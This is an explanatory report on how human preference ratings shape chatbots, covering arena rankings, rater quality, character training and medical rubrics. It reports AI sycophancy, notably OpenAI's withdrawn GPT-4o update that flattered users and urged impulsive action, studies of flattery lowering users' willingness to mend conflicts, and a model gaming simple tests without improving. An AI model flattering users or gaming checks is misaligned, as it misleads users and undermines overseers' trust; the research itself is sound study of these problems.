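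The researchers then had AI judges compare GPT-5.1 with a smaller OpenAI model on programming problems, from the point of view of different users. On the original problems, one of the models won 3% of comparisons when the AI judged as a beginner and 91% when it judged as an advanced programmer. When the researchers also rewrote the problems as a beginner might ask them, the beginner figure rose from 3% to 77%. Rewriting them without a particular user in mind hardly changed that figure. The experiment shows how much a ranking could change, but no humans voted in it, so it doesn't measure how much rankings change in practice.

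Scale's users weren't a cross-section of the public either. Their median age was 31, 89% had a college degree and 57% had an advanced or professional one. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale describes them as casual users rather than enthusiasts, because about 60% made three or fewer comparisons and those who made fewer than 20 supplied 95% of all comparisons. This keeps a few keen voters from dominating the ranking.

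Both companies have a commercial interest in whose votes people trust. Arena sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. The Next Web reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, and that Arena's chief executive says it competes "for the same dollar" as Scale and other labelling companies. Scale promises not to share the preference data behind its ranking with outsiders, which makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to rank well, but also harder for researchers to check the ranking.

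### The GPT-4o update

Companies can also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which don't require comparing answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, trained partly on such clicks. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

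OpenAI rewards its models for several things at once, such as giving answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An extra reward can change a chatbot's behaviour even if the older rewards stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 80% for the main reward and 20% for the thumbs reward, the candid reply still leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't given its real weights, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting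 sycophancy.

The update then passed most of its tests. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so it partly repeated the training signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

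Before each release, experienced staff who know OpenAI's rules for model behaviour also spend time talking to the model. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned mainly about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results from users more weight than the experts' vague unease, which it now calls the wrong decision.

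The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' clicks may be only part of the reason ChatGPT became sycophantic. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. It thinks each of the other changes may also have contributed, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The post-mortem doesn't describe a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it doesn't show how much they mattered. OpenAI also takes responsibility for how it interpreted the feedback. Unlike a click, a written complaint can explain what is wrong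 with a flattering reply. Users also helped reveal the problem, since their feedback after the release was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend.

### Approval now and benefit later

Only some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may have stronger feelings than the rest. Suppose a candid reply mildly satisfies 80% of readers and annoys 20%, while a flattering reply delights half and annoys half. Suppose also that 1% of mildly satisfied readers and 5% of delighted readers click thumbs-up, and 5% of annoyed readers click thumbs-down. If 1,000 people read each reply, the candid one gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and the flattering one gets 25 of each. The flattering reply has a higher share of positive clicks, 50% against 44%, although it annoyed more than twice as many people.

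Even if every user rated every answer, they might do so before they could judge it properly. A user who describes a plan to quit their job and open a café may be glad to read that it's a brilliant idea, but may not know for a year whether the reply was any good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

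How much this matters depends on the question. Someone whose code won't run, or whose request the chatbot misread, knows at once that the reply failed. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Immediate approval is a much poorer guide when a bad reply is pleasant to read and its harms appear later, as they may with personal advice. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for such advice far more than a year earlier.

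As a remedy, OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is sensible but hard to measure. Few users will come back to say how the café turned out, and those who do can't know how it would have gone with different advice. Frequent use is easier to count, but people may return often because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of the withdrawn update. Asking people a month later whether a reply had helped would give better evidence than counting clicks or visits, though it would miss those who didn't answer.

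### Estimating which users choose carefully

Cai and Li propose a way to use people's choices between two answers while discarding those of users who click at random. The main idea is to have two models of unequal quality write the answers. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often than not, while random clickers will choose it about half the time. If μ is the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer, and η is a particular user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, then

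P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user makes 50 comparisons. A fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times, and a random clicker about 25 times. Someone who chose it 31 times, or 62%, would have an estimated attentiveness of 0.5 (0.12 / 0.24). This estimate is rough because a random clicker would also reach 31 or more about 6% of the time. The method therefore starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among all users, combines it with each user's choices, and uses the results to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It does not use the text of the questions or answers.

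Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. They used a reward model to generate careful choices and coin flips to generate careless ones. They then removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining users' choices. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained version in one set of tests.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users' labels | After removing users who seemed careless | After removing users known to be careless |
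|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method helped when the models differed in quality, but it couldn't distinguish careful users from careless ones when both answers came from the same model. In a test on a different set of questions, removing users raised the win rate only from 67% to 68%.

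Real users would be harder to sort because their preferences don't all match one reward model's scores. The main version of the method assumes μ is known and the same for everyone. But a careful user who prefers plain answers might like the two models equally well, choose each half the time, and look exactly like a random clicker. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account. This would help if some people ask about subjects on which the usually weaker model is better, but not if two people want different answers to the same question. The suggested way to estimate μ is to have engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples, so the standard for a careful user would still come partly from experts.

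The method also can't detect a careful user who is wrong. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, a user who always picks the flattering answer will look attentive.

Many users may vote too rarely for anyone to tell whether they are paying attention. Most of Showdown's users made three or fewer comparisons. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user has a 74% chance of picking the stronger model in each comparison, and a 41% chance of picking it three times out of three. A random clicker has a 13% chance of doing the same, so even a perfect record is weak evidence that a user was attentive.

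## How does the choice of raters shape a chatbot's character?

A chatbot's character is its stable manner and dispositions, such as how warm, frank or cautious it is and how readily it disagrees. Raters comparing two answers about tax probably aren't thinking about character. But if they pick the warmer answer often enough, training rewards warmth, and the chatbot may be warm even with users who only want a figure.

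Raters whose tastes differ from those of the intended users might give a chatbot a character those users wouldn't have chosen. This argument depends on three claims: different rater pools reward different traits, training spreads those traits to conversations that no rater saw, and later stages of training leave them in place. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and it is weakest for the last.

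### Traits that raters reward

Researchers can test whether raters reward a particular trait, such as politeness, but they will miss any trait they didn't think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds the traits in the data.

The method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to represent each difference with an average of four out of 32 features. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing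 for any difference in length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems. When used to predict which answer raters preferred, the features beat guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset had explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers being compared, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random.

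Raters in all the datasets liked direct, relevant answers and preferred headings and lists to plain paragraphs, but they disagreed about other traits. The table uses HH-RLHF, the public name for the labels from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic.

| Trait | Favoured in | Rejected in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
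| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing a harmful request | HH-RLHF | Arena |

Some of these effects are large. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refusals that matched the feature most strongly were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

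However, the datasets differ in much more than their raters. The Reddit data come from votes on human-written comments, and a joke that entertains onlookers may annoy the person who asked for help. PRISM's participants were asked to discuss values and controversies, where a flippant answer is riskier than in small talk. For some of the HH-RLHF comparisons, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. The same person might therefore reward a joke in one setting and reject it in another.

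Training on raters' labels can even give a chatbot a trait that the raters don't have. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the raters described their politics as centre or left, so they probably weren't hostile to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A reward model might still learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

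### Different raters, same answers

The effect of the raters is easier to isolate when different raters judge the same answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used MultiPref, in which lay raters, experts and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same pairs of answers. They had another AI model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how often each kind of rater had chosen that answer.

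Their measure, called strength, is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the AI model saw a difference. If one answer is longer in 80% of pairs and raters choose the longer one in 70% of those pairs, kappa is 0.4 and strength is 0.32. A negative strength means raters tended to choose the answer with less of the trait. Findeis and colleagues divided the labels into two sets of expert ratings and two of lay ratings, so the table shows two figures for each group.

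| Trait | Experts | Lay raters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The raters differed most on these five traits, but even here they all leaned the same way. If every pair had one longer answer, the figures for length would mean that experts chose it about 65.5% of the time and lay raters 68.5%. A chatbot trained on the lay raters' labels would probably be a bit more long-winded than one trained on the experts', but wouldn't have a different kind of character. Replacing both groups with GPT-4-Turbo would strengthen the same tendencies.

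Findeis and colleagues suggest that a short list of traits explains more of lay raters' choices than of experts' because lay raters may follow simpler rules. This is plausible. The two sets of ratings within each group are too similar for chance to explain the gap in length. But practising specialists might differ from lay raters more than MultiPref's screened crowdworkers do.

The researchers also compared whole datasets. Arena voters favoured answers that were longer, better formatted, more confident and more factually correct (as rated by the AI model), and marked down answers that admitted uncertainty. PRISM's participants had similar preferences, but favoured politer and less casual language. Movva and colleagues found the same difference in tone with a different method. The two pools of raters may really differ in this way, but the participants were again talking about different things,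 which could also explain the result.

Different pools of raters reward somewhat different traits. The differences are largest between datasets that also differ in their questions and instructions, and smaller when raters judge the same answers. Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings of the same material and also found fairly small differences.

### Agreement and flattery

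If raters prefer answers that agree with them, that could do more harm than a preference for bullet points. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and attributed the flattery partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hired raters might also favor flattering answers.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference labels reward agreeing with the user, including when the user is wrong. An AI grader identified the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and rated each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples checked by three of the researchers, the grader agreed with their majority judgment 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the rejected one.

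| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Two other AI graders also rated the preferred answers as more agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.36 and 0.10, which are modest, though training can exaggerate them.

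How raters treat invalid claims matters most, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. In Community Alignment, it was 4.1 points for valid factual claims and −2.3 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, where raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

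Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that raters teach chatbots to flatter people. That seems fair for those two datasets but less so for Arena, where the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. It also grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes for the user rose. The 23.4 figure is imprecise, because some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, Arena's voters seem to have rewarded agreement when a good adviser would have objected.

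Arena's voters may have had other reasons for their choices. Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been clearer or better informed. Community Alignment's answers all came from one model, which may be why so many of them were equally agreeable. Many of the study's researchers worked at Meta, as did most of the people who built Community Alignment, and Smitha Milli worked on both. The study examined labels but didn't train a model on them, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy they would produce.

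Experiments provide better evidence that people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the approving replies changed participants' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

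| Rating | Imagined conflict, experiment 1 | Imagined conflict, experiment 2 | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had received disapproving replies admitted fault or apologised in 75% of their letters to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% for those who had received approving replies.

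Some of this preference may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery, since Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply to compare with. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. A rater usually compares two answers, and might distrust the flattering one after reading a candid one.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred approval at least as much when the conflict was imaginary as when it was real, so hired raters with no stake in a conversation aren't necessarily immune to flattery. They also found no trait, such as gender or personality, that clearly made the preference stronger or weaker. Changing the demographic mix of a rater pool within the United States therefore probably wouldn't remove the preference for flattery.

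Raters and users both seem to like flattery, so it is a poor example of raters imposing a taste that users don't share. The problem is that flattery can leave users with worse judgement.

### The case of "delve"

Word choice is a small part of a chatbot's character, but it is easy to measure. Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate" in academic writing. One popular explanation is that developers hire many raters in African countries, where such words are supposedly more common in formal English.

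Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that preference training might have promoted. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version was from before the training that makes the model an assistant, and the other was from after it. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before that training and 51.4 times after it, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common in the trained version's text than in the real abstracts.

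The training included other steps besides learning from preferences, so the researchers also tested whether people like these words. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of the promoted words. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the raters that technology companies often hire. They excluded nearly half of these people, mostly for failing attention checks. Across 4,039 ratings, the remaining participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a preference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

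Whether such a slight preference could make a word 80 times as common depends on training settings that developers rarely publish. With some settings it could matter a great deal, and with others hardly at all. A 52.4% majority gives a reward gap of 0.096. For the kind of training described earlier, with InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the mathematically best model would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 120 (e^(0.096/0.02)). With a weight of 0.1, it would multiply them by only 2.6. The effect on any single word would usually be smaller, because the gap is for a whole abstract with several promoted words.

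The experiment can't show that regional English is responsible. All the participants lived in the Global South, so nobody knows whether Americans or Britons would have chosen differently. If they also preferred the promoted words 52.4% of the time, hiring raters from the US or Britain instead would not change this preference. The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing it or any of 20 other notorious words in case a backlash against those words influenced participants' choices.

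There is modest evidence that raters' preferences encourage some overused words, but no evidence here that African English is the cause. Researchers could test this by showing the same 30 pairs to people in several countries.

### From labels to habits

A trait becomes part of a chatbot's character only if it appears in conversations unlike those the raters judged. Movva and colleagues found some evidence that traits spread this way through reward models. A reward model trained on the original Arena votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of a separate test, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons in which voters had most clearly favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 46.2% on the safety questions and did about as well as before on the rest of the test.

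The raters' dislike of refusals therefore carried over to questions from outside Arena, and a fairly small number of labels accounted for much of the difference. However, the test used a reward model, not a chatbot, and refusals are unusually easy to recognize. A taste for jokes might carry over less, because a reward model could learn that raters like jokes only in light conversation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained an actual chatbot, but with AI judges instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude wrote one set of criteria that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their instructions to Claude, but its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views".

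The researchers used each set to train a small Llama model, then tested the models on new messages that invited misplaced agreement. Rewarding a model for sounding supportive in one set of conversations made it more agreeable in others. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on their opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000.

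The effect is small, and it comes from values chosen to produce it. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. But raters who prefer supportive answers could plausibly have a similar effect without wanting flattery.

### The developer's hand

Raters may matter less than this because developers decide what character they want and train the chatbot to have it, for example by giving raters guidelines. Project Lily's guide asks for warmth but lists flattery and a patronising tone as faults, so a contractor who enjoys flattery is still supposed to mark it down. The labels then reflect the developer's taste, to the extent that raters follow the guide.

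Developers can also leave raters out. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and a textbook on RLHF, points out that Anthropic's 2022 work with crowdworkers didn't focus on honesty, because the researchers thought methods other than pure human feedback might teach it better. Later that year, Anthropic introduced a "constitution". RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as a list of plain-text principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers and to produce preference labels. The version Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources.

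In 2024, Anthropic described a separate stage called character training. Interconnects' *Character training* reports that the company first used it for Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2024), Claude writes messages that a user might send and that are relevant to a particular trait, such as questions about values. It then reads a description of its intended character, writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the description. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings.

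Anthropic's process for training Claude's character is very close to ordinary RLHF, except that Claude provides the labels instead of human raters. Anthropic says the process needs no human feedback, but that its researchers are closely involved in choosing and adjusting the traits. So a few employees set the standard, and the choice of human raters could affect it only through earlier stages of training.

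Outsiders can't tell how well this works on Claude. According to *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, the exact details of Anthropic's method weren't public when it trained its earlier models and still aren't. Other researchers have since developed an open version. A model answers questions with and without a written description of the desired character, and direct preference optimisation then trains it to favour the answers it gave with the description. One of the researchers reports in Interconnects that this gave models more expressive personalities than methods that leave the model itself unchanged. That is good evidence that later training can add a character, though it doesn't show that every earlier habit disappears.

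Llama 4 Maverick also shows how much a developer can change a chatbot's manner. Findeis and colleagues compared answers from the version Meta entered on Arena with answers from the version it released. The AI model marked the Arena version's answers as longer and more enthusiastic in almost every pair, with strengths of 0.97 and 0.95, where 1 would mean every pair.

Developers can remove a trait they notice and dislike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that much of character training is controlling specific language, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". A company could presumably do the same with "delve". Later training therefore does not always leave raters' preferences in place. They are more likely to survive in traits that nobody at the company has noticed, or that the company also likes. For example, a description of a chatbot as curious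 and open-minded doesn't specify whether it should answer in bullet points.

But developers don't always get the character they want. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter users. Findeis and colleagues also mention later OpenAI models that kept bringing up goblins, a habit the company traced to flawed personality training. Raters are unlikely to have wanted this, so not every odd trait comes from their taste.

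Information about the user can also affect a chatbot's manner after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of an invented user placed just before that user's message. The profile made inappropriate agreement more common in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase is more than twice the 3-point difference between opposite judging criteria in the training experiment, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable. When a chatbot flatters someone, its memory of them may therefore contribute, as well as its training.

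### Whose taste should count?

Hired raters compare answers to strangers' questions and won't have to live with the chatbot's manner, so their tastes, such as their liking for long answers, matter mainly as evidence of what users like. An exception would be a representative group that the developer had agreed to obey, as in Coyne's authority role.

Users have a much stronger claim, at least in matters of style, but they don't all want the same thing. In the Community Alignment dataset, answering in paragraphs rather than bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, the largest effect in the dataset, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. Ordinary training would give that minority a chatbot they wouldn't choose, even if the rater pool matched the users perfectly. A setting that lets people choose the format would serve them better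 than any change of raters.

The developer's taste is easier to defend when users want something harmful. Arena voters may really dislike refusals, but a company has good reasons not to help with toxic requests. Whose preferences count also affects how models compare. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels that counted against refusals and recalculated Arena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

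A company's own judgement isn't neutral either. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because people come back to chatbots that approve of them. Still, outsiders can more easily criticise a character the company has written down than one that comes from thousands of anonymous labels, provided the company publishes the document and trains the chatbot to follow it.

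None of these studies directly tests whether users would reject a character shaped by the wrong raters. Researchers could train two chatbots on labels from different pools of raters, put both through the same character training, and let intended users choose between them after a few weeks of use. If users couldn't tell the chatbots apart, or had no preference, the choice of pool would matter little for character, however much the labels differed.

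Even that test would leave out the people users talk about. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, participants were less willing to apologise or otherwise mend a real quarrel when the chatbot had taken their side. The other person in the quarrel neither used the chatbot nor rated its answers.

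## Which changes produce better ratings?

Preference data gets worse when raters are careless, lack the knowledge to judge an answer, or have different tastes from the users. A change that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, extra labels cancel out random clicks, but they don't help when raters share a liking for confidently stated errors.

### Choosing and paying raters

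Hiring specialists addresses missing knowledge, and makes most sense where professional training helps a person notice problems, such as a dangerous combination of medicines. Specialists cost more per label, and their labels still aren't verified answers. In MultiPref, the two experts who rated each comparison disagreed half the time. A developer can limit the cost by sending specialists only the answers in their own field.

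Carelessness is cheaper to reduce. A developer can mix test questions with known answers into the ordinary work and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed this arrangement in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* as a game in which the company sets the pay and the rater then decides how hard to work.

Raters who know how the bonus works can put in just enough effort to earn it. Suppose an attentive rater gets 95% of the test questions right, a guess is right half the time, and the bonus requires a score of 80%. With 20 test questions, a rater who guesses on 15% of all comparisons cuts their chance of the bonus from almost 100% to about 92%. With 100 test questions, the same rater still gets the bonus about 99% of the time. A longer test measures effort more precisely, but it also makes it safer to do only enough to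 pass. The company could raise the pass mark to 95%, but then nearly four in ten fully attentive raters would miss the bonus on the 100-question test through bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that, because raters can adjust their effort to the test, adding questions reduces the role of luck in who gets the bonus much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed.

They recommend test questions that have a clear answer and look like all the others. They find candidates by selecting the comparisons that a reward model predicts with the most confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence. They then tested such questions, along with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option", on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. The hidden questions separated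 accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than the attention checks did. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus makes raters more accurate, though.

A reward model can also be highly confident in a wrong answer. If it has learned to favor long, tidy answers, some of its "known answers" will be long, tidy and false, and raters who notice the errors will score worse on the test. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the final set, which costs more but seems necessary when the questions concern facts.

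Screening raters for agreement with the designers is riskier, because it treats a difference of taste as an error. In a hypothetical screening test, half the comparisons depend on facts and half on taste. One candidate gets 95% of the facts right but shares the designers' taste only half the time, so they agree on 72.5% of the test. Another gets 70% of the facts right and shares their taste 85% of the time, so they agree on 77.5%. With a cutoff of 75%, like the soft one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the developer would reject the first candidate and hire the second, who is worse at judging facts. Raters who pass will also tend to agree with each other, which makes the pool look more reliable than it is.

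A developer can avoid this by scoring candidates only on comparisons with verified answers. For questions of taste, it can show candidates the same pairs again some days later and check whether they make the same choices. Testing whether candidates agree with the designers makes sense only when the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the first of Coyne's three roles.

### Separate questions and written criteria

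Coyne's main advice is to rate each quality of an answer separately. Wu and Aji tested a version of this on the faulty answers described earlier, asking for separate verdicts on different qualities instead of one overall choice. The verdicts of AI judges improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but those of crowdworkers did not change significantly. Rating accuracy separately can keep raters from excusing an error because the tone is pleasant, but only if they have noticed the error.

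Separate questions also take longer to answer, and Hosking and colleagues found signs that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they judge particular faults. Giving each question to different people or asking narrower questions would reduce that problem. According to Coyne, DeepMind researchers asked raters in 2022 whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A lay rater can recognise financial advice without knowing whether it is good.

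A rubric takes this further by listing in advance what a good answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria that OpenAI released in 2025. Each criterion describes one expectation and carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

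For a question about taking two medicines together, a physician might give 8 points for naming the interaction, 4 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the interaction in plain language but recommends the unsafe dose would score 3 out of 15, or 20%. The physician sets the criteria and their points in advance, so an answer gets no credit for sounding confident.

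Physicians still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In the 29,511 cases studied, an average of about two physicians applied the same criterion to the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every case has a correct verdict, at least 11% of the judgements were wrong. The study used general criteria that apply to many conversations, and criteria written for one conversation may be easier to apply.

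Writing criteria for each conversation takes a lot of work, but an AI model can then apply them to any number of answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had a median of 12 criteria each, of which about ten on average were specific to the conversation. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 for agreement with HealthBench's physicians, where 1 would be a perfect match. HealthBench had reported 0.709, so the result is at least repeatable.

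AI graders make more errors on some kinds of criteria than on others. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online medical consultations in China, compared AI graders with a panel of physicians on 1,797 criteria. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians, corrected for chance, was 0.92 for content an answer should avoid but only 0.77 for content it should include. The physicians seem to have been more willing than GPT-5 to accept that an answer had covered a point.

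The bigger weakness is that a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that medical rubrics miss clinically important errors because no criterion covers them. More specific criteria helped graders distinguish good answers from bad ones by giving them facts to check. A general criterion such as "the treatment is appropriate" covers more mistakes, but only if the grader knows enough to recognise them, which a non-expert may not.

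This matters more when developers use rubrics for training as well as testing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on checklists worked significantly better than training on overall scores from a rating scale. But the model in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment learned to pass the two simplest tests without getting better at the task, and a chatbot could similarly learn to satisfy a dozen criteria without giving better answers. Physicians would need to keep reading some answers without a checklist.

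Rubrics also work less well for judging manner. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each went through ten medical scenarios with human doctors and two AI systems. The resulting rankings matched closely on the total score from a rubric written for each case (0.915, where 1 means the same order), but poorly on more subjective questions, such as how clearly the doctor explained things. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but a checklist probably wouldn't make people agree about what feels clear to them.

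### Time, evidence and AI critics

Lay raters could catch more errors if checking were easier. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. More careful raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The 475 participants, recruited through Prolific, could search the web but had no special skill in checking facts.

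Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six was right 80.6% of the time. Five raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%, so these raters must have got many of the same sentences wrong. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

The AI was less accurate when it was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the sentences, which also kept the amount of human rating low.

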